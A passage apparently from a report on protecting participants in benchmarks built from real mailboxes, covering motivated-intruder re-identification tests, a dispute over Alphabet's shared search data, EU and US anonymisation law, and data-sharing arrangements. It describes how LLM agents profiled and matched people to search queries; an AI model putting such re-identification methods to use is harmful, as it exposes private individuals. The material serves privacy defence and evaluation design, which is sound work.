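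Masking is probably weak for email too, because its weakness depends on how people describe their lives and not on the interview format, but the percentages do not carry over. A speaker in AgentDoxx says about 800 words, and nearly half of the personal details come up in the first answer. A mailbox may contain a thousand times as much text, with the useful details spread over years. The film forum results suggest that more material makes a person easier to match, but an agent would also have to find the few revealing messages among thousands about deliveries and meeting times. These experiments did not measure how well it can do that.

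An agent reading Nora's mailbox could mistake a friend's job or home town for hers. It could also use the other people who appear in the mailbox to find her choir and then identify her.

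## Measuring the remaining risk before release

The number of participants someone could identify in a new dataset depends on what those participants wrote, what the masking missed and who tries to identify them. A builder therefore can't infer it from the identification rates for scientists, forum users and Swiss residents, but can estimate it by having a team try to identify participants from the protected records before anyone else receives them.

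### The motivated intruder test

Regulators call such a trial a motivated intruder test. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes an intruder who is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know the target. The intruder could be a journalist, an estranged partner, a stalker, an industrial spy or a researcher who wants to expose a weakness. For valuable data, the builder should also consider intruders who have specialist skills or are willing to break the law. The ICO published this guidance in March 2025, according to RPC's *ICO publishes new guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, and is now reviewing it because the law has changed.

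The builder starts by naming the likely attackers and what each of them knows. For Nora's history, they might include these:

| Attacker | Starts with | Looks for |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger with a web agent | One released history | The name of its owner |
| A singer in Nora's choir | Nora's name, job and hobbies, and the knowledge that she took part | Her history among the others |
| A company that licenses the data | All the histories and its own customer records | Customers who match a history |

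Attacks by people who know the participants are the hardest to test. D'Entremont and colleagues summarise a trial on the 2021 census results for England and Wales in which 30 staff members made 81 claims to have identified someone, 59 of them about family and friends. But asking a real friend of Nora's to test her mailbox would let that friend read her mail. A builder can instead ask Nora to list what her colleagues and fellow singers know about her, and give the list to a tester who has never met her.

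The builder then chooses which histories the team will attack. The team can attack every history in a small dataset. In a large one, it should attack a random sample to estimate the average risk and, separately, the histories that look most exposed to see how bad the worst cases are.

The builder should set the acceptable success rate before the attack, to avoid choosing one afterwards that the data happen to meet. The ICO asks only that identification be "sufficiently remote", without giving a number. Under the Ontario privacy regulator's guidelines, according to BLG's *De-identification of personal information and the new IPC Ontario guidelines* (2025), the risk must stay below 5% if re-identification would seriously invade people's privacy, and may reach 9% if it would do little harm.

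During the attack, the testers log all their hours, including unproductive ones, and record each claim with their confidence in it. Someone who knows the true names then checks the claims. This step matters because testers are often wrong, and only 40 of the 81 census claims were correct. In another test that d'Entremont and colleagues describe, a team spent 170 hours on a report about a clinical study with 500 patients and produced six suspected matches, all with low confidence.

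Giving the testers different amounts of information can also show which field causes the risk. In a British test on two surveys, each with 50 targets, testers correctly matched 6 people in the first survey using free sources and 12 after buying commercial data. In the second, they matched 1 person before receiving a code for the small area where each household lived, and 18 after. A benchmark builder could run the same comparison with and without clock times or place types.

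### From a success rate to a risk

The test measures how often an attack succeeds, but the overall risk also depends on whether anyone attacks. The usual formula is

R = P(A) × P(D|A),

where P(A) is the probability of an attack and P(D|A) is the probability that it leads to disclosure. An "attack" here includes a leak and accidental recognition by someone who is using the data for its intended purpose.

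Suppose testers identify four of 40 participants, so P(D|A), the probability of identification given an attack, is 10%. If the builder publishes the data, anyone can attack them, so the cautious value for P(A), the probability of an attack, is 1. The risk is then 10%, twice Ontario's stricter limit of 5%. If the builder instead licenses the data to a few audited laboratories and estimates a 30% chance of an attack, the risk is 3%, which is within the limit.

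The formula is weak because a builder can measure only one of its two factors, the success rate of an attack. If the chance of an attack is actually 60%, the risk in the example is 6% and the data fail. A builder should therefore report the success rate separately, so that readers who doubt the assumed chance of an attack can substitute their own.

Ontario's method is also meant for tables. It relies on k-anonymity, which Rapports minoritaires' *Analyse critique de De identification Guidelines for structured data* (2026) points out is hard to apply when one person appears in several places in a database. Nora appears in thousands of messages, so a builder can use the 5% limit for her history but has to measure the success rate by attacking the data.

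### 98,501 targets in Google's search data

The largest test of this kind is d'Entremont and colleagues' attack on the Google searches that Alphabet must share with its rivals. Between 19 October and 9 November 2026, a team of six searched six months of protected data from Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Spain. They acted as an analyst at a rival search engine trying to identify the people who made the searches.

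The team mostly chose people from the public programmes of conferences, festivals and sports events. These programmes list names, places and dates, and visitors often search for things back home while they are away. If Nora spoke at a congress in Barcelona, for example, a search made there that week for the opening hours of Oldbridge library might well be hers.

For most targets, language models did nearly all the work. One model compiled a profile from public web pages, and Google's Gemini picked distinctive terms from it. A database query then retrieved searches containing those terms from the right region, language and days, and Gemini proposed which of them belonged to the target. In the earlier runs, a team member reviewed the proposals before Alphabet checked them, but later proposals went straight to Alphabet.

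Alphabet compared each proposal with the name on the Google account behind the searches:

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Targeted | 98,501 |
| Matched with at least one search | 1,972 |
| Match correct for at least one search | 93 |
| Match wrong | 1,118 |
| Unclear, for example because the user was not signed in | 761 |

The team re-identified 93 of 98,501 people, or 0.094%. Fewer than 5% of the matches it proposed were confirmed, and a real attacker could not have told which ones. A correct match also revealed little, typically connecting the person to a single group of at most three searches.

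Human review made the proposals more reliable. Excluding cases that Alphabet could not resolve at all, 11.3% of reviewed proposals were correct, compared with 5.2% of unreviewed ones. But the reviewed runs identified only 0.045% of their targets, compared with 0.122% for the runs without review. Part of this difference may be because the two groups of runs had different targets.

The whole project took 283 hours, or about three hours per verified match. At the average EU labour cost of €34.90 an hour, each match cost about €105, not counting computing or Alphabet's time. D'Entremont and colleagues consider this too cheap to deter anyone.

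Alphabet funded the study, supplied the data and checked the matches, but had no part in choosing the attacks. The company opposes the measures under test, so a low success rate does not serve its interests, and it had more reason to confirm doubtful matches than to reject them.

### Deriving the 0.47% threshold

Before the attack, d'Entremont and colleagues calculated that a success rate above 0.47% would be too high. They started from 5%, the strictest limit they found in standards for non-public sensitive data, and adjusted it in three steps.

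The first adjustment allows for correct matches that a test fails to confirm. The researchers assumed that a match depends on two facts and that each fact is wrong 5% of the time, so both are right about 90% of the time. An earlier review had found that testers could verify only 23% of suspected matches. Multiplying the two gives 0.207, and

0.05 × 0.207 ≈ 0.01.

A confirmed rate of 1% would thus correspond to a true rate of about 5%.

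They next allowed for the contracts that bind recipients. They put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30% and the chance of a leak at 12.6%, a figure for breaches of American health data. If V is the share of people whom attackers can identify, the risk from the two together is

1 − (1 − 0.3V)(1 − 0.126V).

This stays at or below 0.01 as long as V is no more than 2.35%.

Finally, they assumed that five teams would attack independently with similar methods. For the five together to identify no more than 2.35% of people, each can identify at most about 0.47%. The measured rate of 0.094% is a fifth of that limit.

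Several of these inputs are conventions or borrowed figures. The 30% comes from Ontario's guidelines and a handbook by two members of the team, and the 12.6% comes from the same handbook. Some choices were cautious, however. Alphabet fully resolved 61% of the proposals, far more than the 23% assumed in the calculation, so the first adjustment made the threshold stricter than necessary.

Changing the assumptions changes the verdict in some cases:

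| Case | Success rate | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.094% | 0.47% | Below |
| 50% chance of a deliberate attack | 0.094% | 0.32% | Below |
| All unclear matches counted as correct | 0.867% | 0.47% | Above |
| Only targets around Mechelen, Belgium | 0.671% | 0.47% | Above |
| Only targets in Granada, Spain | 0.331% | 0.47% or 0.32% | Above the stricter one |
| More than about 25 teams | 0.094% | Below 0.094% | Above |

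The first failing case is unrealistic because the rate would reach 0.47% only if nearly half of the unclear matches were correct, and fewer than 8% of the fully resolved matches were. The result for Mechelen comes from one person among 149 targets, so it is weak evidence about the region. The result for Granada comes from four people among 1,207 targets.

More worryingly, the average over all attack methods probably understates what a practised attacker could do, because someone who learned which method worked best would stop using the others. One automated version of the attack on event participants identified 23 of 7,029 people, or 0.327%, which is also slightly above the stricter threshold.

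The result also assumes that Google's software catches most direct identifiers, since d'Entremont and colleagues did not look for names or phone numbers it had missed. Instead, they calculated the recall it would need, which is the share of identifiers it would have to catch. With the 5% limit and the same allowance for contracts and leaks, the software could miss up to 11.9% of identifiers, a recall of 0.88. Without any allowance for contracts, it would need 0.95. With the contracts and the adjustment for errors and verification, it would need 0.976.

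Published de-identification tools for medical notes achieve recall between 0.86 and 0.996, but irregularly typed search queries are harder to de-identify. d'Entremont and colleagues did not know the recall of Google's filter.

### Why Sánchez and colleagues rejected the same measures

Sánchez and colleagues attacked the same kind of data from the same six months and concluded that the measures fail. They reported identifying a dozen or so people from the 100 most exposed self-descriptions. That success rate of about 12% is more than a hundred times the other team's 0.094%.

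Both rates can be correct because their denominators differ. Dividing a dozen people by all 421,314 self-descriptions gives 0.003%, although the true share must be higher because nobody examined the rest. The two teams disagree about which rate to use when deciding whether the data are safe.

#### The average person or every person

Sánchez and colleagues argue that anonymisation exists mainly to protect people with rare records, whose risk an average conceals. A small percentage can also be a large number of people, since 0.1% of a population of 458 million is 458,000. The test in EU law is whether a person is identifiable, so the safety of most other people does not help someone whose query contains her own name.

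d'Entremont and colleagues answer that the law considers the means someone is reasonably likely to use, and that no regulator demands zero risk. Standards accept an average when only approved recipients can access the data. But they concede that an average leaves room for outliers, and that the EDPB appears to require an insignificant risk for everyone.

Their own formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a woman has typed her full name and a health problem into one query, and any attacker who looks for such queries would identify her. For her, V is 1, and the risk is

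1 − (1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.126) ≈ 39%.

That is far above 5%, even though the average for the dataset is tiny.

The 0.094% figure, though, cannot be multiplied by the population to conclude that some 430,000 Europeans are identifiable. The targets had unusually detailed public profiles, which made them easier to find than most people. But a single team with three weeks and a few methods cannot have found everyone who was identifiable.

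#### Whom the attacker looks for

A blackmailer or fraudster may not care whose secret it is, so they would search for the records that are easiest to re-identify. Sánchez and colleagues did this, and their searches and ranking cost less than $50 in total. When they narrowed the self-descriptions to queries about numerology, they reported identifying five of the people behind the top 15.

d'Entremont and colleagues hardly tested this kind of attack. They examined 24 groups of searches without a target in mind and found two suspected matches. Alphabet checked matches only in batches of at least ten, so nobody ever verified these two. The 0.094% therefore applies to attackers who start with a person, and says almost nothing about those who start with a revealing query.

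Their best reply is that Sánchez and colleagues could check their matches only against public sources. In d'Entremont and colleagues' own test, most of the matches that a team member had reviewed and found plausible were wrong. This is a good reason to doubt the exact count of a dozen. But those wrong matches mostly relied on indirect clues, such as a home town or an employer, whereas the Spanish queries contained a full name with two surnames, so their error rate is probably much lower. Sánchez and colleagues also need only some identifiable people to make their case, so the objection would fail even if only a few of their matches were correct.

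#### Whether contracts count

Sánchez and colleagues argue that a contract cannot make data anonymous, because it does not stop a malicious employee or a leak, and the parties may change or ignore it. d'Entremont and colleagues agree that contracts alone are not enough, but argue that audits, separate computer systems and penalties make an attack less likely. In their calculation, they still assume a 30% chance that a recipient attacks, and they also count leaks.

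This dispute has little effect on whether the measures pass, which depends mainly on whether one judges them by the average or by the worst case. If contracts have no effect and an attack is certain, V has to stay below 1% instead of 2.35%, and the limit for each of five teams becomes 0.2%. The measured rate is still less than half of that limit. For the woman who typed her own name, the risk rises from 39% to 100%, but both are unacceptable.

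The two teams also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that the measures leave personal information about other people in the queries, and neither thinks the measures clearly prevent attribute disclosure. d'Entremont and colleagues describe only the risk of identity disclosure as insignificant.

The stricter view is right for a public benchmark, where d'Entremont and colleagues also consider the maximum risk particularly relevant. An average risk is easier to defend when a few audited recipients hold billions of separate queries than when anyone can download the full histories of 42 people.

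### Testing a benchmark with 42 participants

Suppose a builder has 42 participants, as many as JARVIS-Bench, and a team of testers identifies none of them. This does not show that the risk is zero. If each participant has the same chance p of being found, and the attempts are independent, the chance of finding nobody is (1 − p)⁴². Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/42) ≈ 6.9%.

If the true success rate were as high as 6.9%, a team would still fail to re-identify anyone in one test out of 20. This rate is the 95% upper bound, and it exceeds Ontario's 5% limit for a public release. For a licensed release with a 30% chance of an attack, the risk is 2.1% (30% of 6.9%).

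The same calculation shows how many people a team would have to attack, without a single success, to rule out a given rate:

| Success rate to rule out | People needed |
|---|---|
| 9% | 32 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.47% | 636 |

Very few benchmarks of account histories have 636 participants, so a small builder can't match the precision of the Google test. The 0.47% figure would also be the wrong target, because it depends on contracts and on how hard it is to verify matches. A builder knows every participant's name and can therefore check every claimed match.

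In a dataset this small, the choice between average and worst-case risk also matters little. One identified person out of 42 is already 2.4%, five times the Google threshold, so the dataset can meet a limit below 2.4% only if the testers identify nobody.

The 6.9% bound treats the 42 people as a random sample from a larger group, which is useful for a builder who plans to recruit more people in the same way. But if the team has attacked every history in the release, there are no untested people for the bound to cover. The remaining risk is that a different attacker would succeed, such as a better agent or someone who sings in Nora's choir, and the bound does not measure that risk. A second team using other methods would tell the builder more about it than extra participants would.

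The attempts may not be independent either. If all the volunteers share an employer, a team that discovers this might go from identifying none of them to identifying a dozen.

A re-identification test that finds nobody is more convincing if the same testers can identify people from unprotected histories. With the participants' consent, the builder could mix in a few histories that still contain known identifying clues. If the testers miss those too, they were probably not skilled or persistent enough for the test to be good evidence that the risk is low.

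The testers also have to avoid disclosing the data themselves. Pasting a sentence from Nora's email into a search engine sends it to another company. In d'Entremont and colleagues' study, the testers could enter single facts, such as a place or a keyword, into outside tools, but not the text of a query.

A successful re-identification is much easier to interpret than a failed attempt. If a tester finds Nora through the jar of honey, the builder knows that her history is identifiable and which message revealed her identity. The builder can change that message, look for similar clues in the other 41 histories, and repeat the test. The repeat test needs new testers, since the first ones already know who she is.

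The result also goes out of date. The ICO advises organisations to reassess the risk when new attacks or new public data appear, and before new recipients get access. In Ontario, the typical interval between assessments is two or three years, according to BLG. That is a long time when the most likely attack uses a language model, because a stronger model may appear within months. If a builder has already published the histories, a later test can reveal a problem that the builder can hardly fix, because others will have copies.

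## What may be called anonymous, and how to share what may not

Because the GDPR does not cover anonymous data, anyone may copy them, publish them or train a model on them, and the people they came from have no right to ask for deletion. A builder who wrongly calls 42 mailboxes anonymous denies the participants rights they still have. The builder may also be fined. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over "anonymised" data that were not anonymous.

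### When a person counts as identifiable

Data are personal if they relate to a person and somebody can identify that person. Nora's email asking Tom whether Priya could sing her solo relates to all three of them. In the EDPB's sense of "record", the email can belong to all three people's records, so a builder who protects Nora needs to protect Tom and Priya too.

The EDPB defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which does not require a name. An advertising company that recognises a visitor by their browser settings and chooses adverts accordingly has identified the visitor without knowing who they are.

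The legal test is whether anyone could identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used. The courts exclude means that are impossible, illegal, or take disproportionate time, money and work. The remaining chance of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero, and the EDPB gives no percentage. The EDPB does not accept a company's lack of skills as an excuse, because the company could hire someone who has them. It considers a lack of motive poor protection, because motives change and people also identify others by accident. It also says cost is seldom an obstacle, and expects AI agents to lower it further.

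An attack can succeed in the legal sense even if it identifies just one person in a large dataset, but the attacker must be able to tell that the result is right. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attacker estimates the salaries of all employees in a large organisation. One estimate is reliable, but the attacker can only guess which, so the attack does not count as successful.

This example is relevant to the dispute over Google's search data. When d'Entremont and colleagues started from named people, they made few correct matches, and a real attacker could not have told those from the wrong ones. By the EDPB's reasoning, much of that attack would not count as identification. The example does not support the same conclusion about the queries that Sánchez and colleagues found, in which people had typed their own full names.

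### Why the answer depends on who holds the data

The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided on 4 September 2025. It concerned compensation for the shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, according to the official notice of the CJEU's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, collected their comments, replaced the names with codes, and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation* points out that Deloitte never received the database that linked the codes to people.

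Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would get their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, reprimanded the SRB. A lower court annulled the reprimand because the EDPS had not shown that Deloitte could identify the writers.

The CJEU overturned that judgment and sent the case back. It held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. It also held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person", as quoted in Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*. Whether they are personal for a recipient depends on whether that recipient has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. But the SRB could not defend itself by arguing that Deloitte didn't know who the people were. According to Jones Day's *CJEU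 clarifies scope of personal data in EDPS v SRB decision* (2025), the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and at that point the SRB knew who they were.

A benchmark builder is in the SRB's position. Before Nora donates her mailbox, the builder has to tell her which laboratories will receive it, even if none of them could find out whose it is.

The ruling also gives a laboratory only limited help. If the laboratory only runs tests on the builder's instructions, the EDPB judges the data from the builder's position, so the data are personal for both. The laboratory's own means of identifying the participants count only if the laboratory decides why and how to use the mailboxes. Even then, the data are personal if the laboratory is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who could identify the participants.

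### Three criteria for a dataset

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026* turn the legal test into three technical criteria.

**No Record Isolation** means the data contain no unique combination of values that relates to one person. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* describes the EDPB's example of five patients, each with a sex, a date of birth, a postcode and a diagnosis. Every combination is unique, so the dataset fails. The 3-anonymous profiles of Nora and the other donors would pass only if the builder published them without the diagnoses or the emails. A mailbox fails even with the names replaced, because two people's ten thousand messages would still differ.

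**No Linkage** means that nobody can connect a record "with certainty or high likelihood" to the same person's record in another dataset, according to William Fry's *The EDPB's anonymisation standard new draft guidelines*. The EDPB considers this likely for information that nobody has recorded elsewhere, such as answers to an opinion survey without demographic details. Email is nearly the opposite, because every message Nora sent to Tom is also in Tom's mailbox. He could match the two copies from a few sentences even if the builder had changed all the names and dates.

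**No Inference** means that nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion. A conclusion is specific if it is about one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could also affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data, not just on general knowledge. In an EDPB example, an app company removes direct identifiers from its users' movements but keeps a 24-hour track for each user. The tracks don't meet the No Inference criterion because anyone can infer home and work addresses from them.

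A dataset that fails one of these criteria may still be anonymous, so the builder has to check whether the failure lets anyone single out a person, with linked data if necessary. Suppose an outsider can link a table to another source by sex, year of birth and a shortened postcode. If several people share those values and the second source adds nothing that tells them apart, the link identifies nobody. If the second source adds a name, the table is personal data. In any other case, the builder tests the combined data against the three criteria again.

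The builder can run the analysis in two ways. Under what the EDPB calls the simplified approach, the builder checks whether anybody could identify someone from the data, regardless of the differences between holders. This may lead the builder to treat some anonymous data as personal. Under the contextual approach, the builder assesses each holder's knowledge and resources separately. This follows the law more closely, but the builder may overlook something a holder can do. The builder can start with the simplified approach and use the contextual one only if the data fail the first test.

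Another of the EDPB's examples shows how much the contextual approach depends on who can get the data. A research institute keeps a table of patients on a well-protected system. It assumes the table may leak one day, so it includes hackers and accidental recipients in its analysis. It leaves out the patients' friends and relatives because they are very unlikely to receive a leaked copy. A builder who publishes mailboxes has to include Nora's friends, since they can download the data.

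The risk also has to be insignificant for every person in the dataset. If 41 mailboxes meet the standard but Nora's jar of honey still identifies her, the EDPB treats the whole collection as containing personal data as long as the builder handles the mailboxes together. Removing Nora's mailbox and storing it separately would solve this, provided the other 41 do meet the standard.

A builder also cannot rely on a judgement made about another dataset. The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), wrote to the European Commission in May 2026 about the draft measures for Google's search data, and warned that they might not be sufficient for anonymisation where the legal or practical circumstances differ.

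#### What could still change

The guidelines are a consultation draft, with comments due by 30 October 2026 (Chatzitheodorou, 2026, *It's all 'relative'*), so the final text may differ. The final version needs to clarify whether meeting all three criteria is enough to presume that data are anonymous. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), such data "can be presumed anonymous" in one passage of the draft but only "may be" anonymous in another.

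The GDPR's definition of personal data has not changed, although the Commission proposed narrowing it in November 2025. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that, under the proposal, data would not necessarily have been personal just because someone could use them to identify a person. The member states rejected this change in October 2026 and kept the current definition in their negotiating position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the member states also want new wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position. A builder should therefore not plan a release around a narrower definition.

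### The American rules

American law has no general test like the GDPR's. As Rijo observes, de-identification serves a legal purpose rather than a technical one, because it determines which data a law regulates, and each American law sets its own standard.

HIPAA offers two routes to de-identification. An organisation can remove the 18 listed types of identifier, provided it has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Alternatively, it can have a statistical expert determine and document that an anticipated recipient is very unlikely to identify anyone, even with other reasonably available information. The expert route resembles the EDPB's contextual approach because both depend on who will receive the data.

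HIPAA applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and companies that handle patient data for any of these. It usually doesn't apply to someone building a dataset from mailboxes collected directly from volunteers, even if many of the emails are about illness.

State laws apply more broadly. The California Consumer Privacy Act covers for-profit businesses whose revenue or trade in data exceeds certain thresholds, which includes many technology companies but not most universities. It defines data as de-identified if nobody can reasonably use them to infer information about a particular consumer or otherwise link them to that consumer. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep the data de-identified, publicly commit not to re-identify them, and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules.

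Contracts are part of California's definition, but they count for much less in the EU. The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban on re-identification as a legal prohibition. A contract can only supplement technical measures, and the builder has to ask whether anyone could verify and enforce it.

### Forty-two mailboxes and three holders

Suppose a builder has masked 42 mailboxes, and testers identified nobody. The builder keeps the originals, gives the masked mailboxes to a laboratory for the laboratory's own research, and considers publishing them. The table also shows what would happen under HIPAA if the builder were a hospital, and under California law if it were a large company.

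| Holder | GDPR | HIPAA, if a hospital is the builder | California, if a large company is the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | Personal | Originals remain protected | Not de-identified while the builder can link mailboxes to donors |
| The laboratory | Probably personal | Outside the rules if the hospital followed either route | De-identified if nobody can reasonably link them to a person and a contract binds the laboratory |
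| The public | Personal | Outside the rules if the hospital followed either route | Not de-identified without terms that bind everyone who downloads them |

The builder's own copy is the easiest to rule out as anonymous, because the builder has the consent forms and knows who donated each mailbox. Deleting the originals and the list of names would help, but the staff have read the emails and would remember some of the donors. The GDPR also applies to the masking itself, so the builder needs a legal basis for that step and, for health information, an additional exemption.

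The laboratory is the hardest case. It has web agents, its employees may know a participant, and a test on 42 people cannot show that the laboratory would identify nobody. A promise not to identify anyone doesn't remove these means of doing so. The builder's argument would be stronger if the laboratory could read the mailboxes only on a machine without internet access or any way to export text. Even then, the EDPB would expect the builder to consider what the people reading them already know. Treating the mailboxes as personal data is safer for both parties, because doing so mistakenly would only create some unnecessary paperwork, while wrongly treating them as anonymous would leave the participants without protection.

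A readable mailbox released to the public probably could not be called anonymous. Tom, who has the other half of the correspondence, could download it, and so could everyone else Nora has written to.

The HIPAA column looks more permissive because the fixed list leaves much of a mailbox untouched. But a hospital that tests its data may no longer be able to rely on that list. If its own testers had found Nora through her emails, the hospital would know that the remaining information could identify her, and it would have to change the emails or use an expert.

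### Open download

Mailboxes that remain personal data can still be useful for a benchmark, but the builder needs to consider what happens to them after the first release. Open download is best for science because anyone can rerun a test, find errors in the answer key and compare a new model with old ones on identical data.

It is also the hardest to undo. If Nora withdraws a year later, the builder can leave her mailbox out of the next version but cannot delete the copies other people have made, and probably doesn't know who has them.

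Some of those copies may end up in training data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) describe the automated collection of web pages as large-scale and often done without the knowledge of the people concerned. They suggest that AI developers leave out websites that clearly object to scraping. A builder can post such an objection, but it works only if developers respect it and nobody reposts the files elsewhere.

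A model trained on the mailboxes might reproduce parts of Nora's emails for strangers, and its developer could not easily remove them from the model. The model might also memorize that Priya sang the solo, and would then answer the benchmark question correctly without searching. The score would no longer measure what the builder designed the task to measure.

These objections hardly apply to invented mailboxes, although training a model on them can still make its evaluation scores unreliable. With real mailboxes, participants would have to accept that withdrawing after publication has almost no effect, and the dataset's builder would still lack consent from the people they corresponded with.

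### Access under an agreement

A builder can instead give copies only to laboratories that sign an agreement, as ReaLMem plans to do with its photographs. The agreement should name the people who may read the mailboxes and forbid them to identify anyone, share the data or train models on it. It should also set a date for deleting the data and a deadline for acting on a withdrawal. When Nora withdraws, the builder can then ask every laboratory to confirm in writing that it has deleted her mailbox.

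But the builder can rarely check that confirmation. Backups, cached files and a former employee's notes may survive. The builder can also rarely check whether a laboratory has followed the ban on training, which the laboratory can break by accident if it stores test data next to training data.

To make violations easier to detect, the dataset's builder can plant a different invented message in each laboratory's copy and leave it out of all the tasks. If the message later appears on a website, or a model can complete it from the first few words, the builder knows which copy leaked. This makes the contract easier to enforce, though it does not bring the data back.

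A laboratory that tests a commercial model hosted by an outside company sends that company a copy of the emails, so the agreement has to cover the company too. Other laboratories can reproduce the results if they accept the same terms, although a small university may lack the secure systems or legal staff to qualify.

### Testing models without releasing the data

The builder can also keep the mailboxes private and run the tests for everyone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for part of *GUIGuard-Bench*, a benchmark about agents that operate phones and computers by looking at the screen. The benchmark's screenshots, taken from 241 tasks in real apps and websites, often show private and public information side by side.

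They had good reason not to rely on software to find the private parts. Eight models averaged 89.0% accuracy at detecting whether an Android screenshot contained anything private, but they located only 52.9% of the private items. On desktop screenshots, which are more crowded, they located 13.5%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues divided the tasks almost equally:

| Part | Tasks | Screenshots | Who can download it |
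|---|---|---|---|
| Real, public | 121 | 2,002 | Anyone |
| Real, private | 120 | 2,078 | Nobody outside the project |
| Invented | 390 | 8,587 | Anyone |

The public part replaces the account holder's name with "Tim Bench", uses random digits for phone numbers, and swaps sensitive chats for generated ones where necessary. The invented part is extra material that the experiments did not use.

To have a model tested on the private part, its developer gives the researchers access to an endpoint, an address where a program can send the model questions and receive answers. The researchers test every model with the same prompts, settings and scoring program. They return only overall scores, not screenshots or answers to individual questions.

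The developer never receives the dataset as a file, but the screenshots still leave the researchers' computers because each question is sent to the endpoint with its image. Protection therefore depends on the endpoint's operator promising to use the images only for this test, keep nothing beyond temporary operating logs, and not train on the images or have staff look at them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues say the test should not take place if the operator cannot guarantee this. In their own experiments, they used real parts of the benchmark to test proprietary models that run on companies' servers, so private screenshots have already gone to several companies.

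A builder can close this gap for open-weight models by downloading the model and running it on a computer without internet access, so the mailboxes stay where they are. Developers of closed models would have to hand over their model weights, which are their most valuable files, and few are likely to do that for a benchmark.

Withdrawal works much better here than with downloads. If a participant withdraws or makes a verified request for deletion, the researchers remove the affected screenshots from all later tests and record the change in a public log without revealing the content. Removing screenshots makes scores harder to compare. If Nora's mailbox was unusually difficult, models tested after she leaves get a slightly easier benchmark. The builder should number each version of the benchmark and, where old models are still available, retest them on the new version.

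Outsiders cannot check the scores on the private half, so the researchers record the versions of the data, code, prompts and scoring model, the time of the test and the number of repeated requests to make an audit possible. Anyone can also repeat the experiments on the public half, which the researchers consider large enough to reproduce the main trends. A builder with 42 mailboxes could do something similar by publishing wholly invented mailboxes with the same kinds of tasks. If a model does far better on the invented mailboxes than on the real ones, the invented ones are probably too easy.

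### Evaluation on participants' own machines

The most protective arrangement leaves the data with the people they came from. Wang, Lin and colleagues tried this with 15 participants in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (May 2026). Each person downloaded their own records from services such as Amazon, Google and X, and the raw files stayed on that person's computer. The researchers received only overall results and summary statistics.

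In one experiment, an agent read a year of someone's records and ranked a list of products. The list contained the items the person bought in the following three months and 40 similar ones the researchers added. With the Amazon records alone, the agent ranked at least one purchased item in its top five in 86.6% of 351 tests. Adding Google searches and YouTube activity raised this to 90.0%. To avoid giving the answer away, the researchers left out Google records from the week before each prediction. The study shows that researchers can measure a difference of 3.4 percentage points in assistants' performance without collecting anyone's history.

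But the agents used Claude models, which run on remote servers, so any text they read had to leave the participant's computer. Wang, Lin and colleagues first converted the records into de-identified versions, which reduced what the model provider could see. They do not report testing whether anyone could identify a participant from those versions. Running an open-weight model on the participant's computer would avoid the transfer, if the computer is powerful enough.

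A participant can withdraw by deleting the program and its files. The published averages remain, and they can reveal something if the researchers update them carelessly. Suppose a study reports that 15 people made 20 health-related searches a month on average. One person leaves, and a new version gives an average of 15 for the other 14. Anyone can calculate that the person who left made

15 × 20 − 14 × 15 = 90

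searches. Researchers can prevent this by leaving the old figures unchanged or waiting until several people have joined or left.

The main weakness is poor reproducibility, because nobody else can rerun the experiment on the same records or inspect a surprising answer. Testing next year's model would require the same 15 people to take part again, with files they may have lost or edited. If one participant's export was incomplete, the researchers might not notice. The method suits a study of whether an additional data source helps, but not a benchmark that developers want to use for several years.

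| Way of sharing | Effect of withdrawal | Copies | Entry into training data | Who can repeat the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Future versions only | Unlimited | Likely sooner or later | Anyone |
| Agreement | Laboratories must delete, but the builder can rarely check | At least one per laboratory | Forbidden, but possible | Other laboratories that sign |
| Restricted endpoint | Removal from later tests | The builder's, plus any that endpoint operators keep | Depends on the operators | The builder |
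| Participants' machines | Immediate, apart from published results | None, unless a remote model reads the data | Depends on the model provider | The participants |

For 42 real mailboxes, the best combination is probably an invented set that anyone can download and a private set that the builder keeps. The builder can run open-weight models on the private set without sending the emails anywhere, and can use remote models only if the participants have agreed and the provider guarantees that it will not keep the emails or train on them. Developers will have to trust the builder's scores on the private set, but this is a smaller drawback than giving strangers permanent copies of other people's mail.

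### Claiming only what the builder did and tested

The description of a dataset often makes a stronger claim than the work behind it supports. Masking names is a fact about the procedure, while "anonymous" is a legal conclusion about everyone who might hold the data. The EDPB asks organisations to document both the processing and the tests, and each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
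|---|---|
| "We replaced names and phone numbers" | A description of the method |
| "We found 94% of identifiers" | A count on a sample with known identifiers |
| "Our testers identified nobody" | The number of people attacked, the methods, the hours and what the testers knew |
| "The data are anonymous for this laboratory" | An analysis of what the laboratory and anyone it may share with could do |
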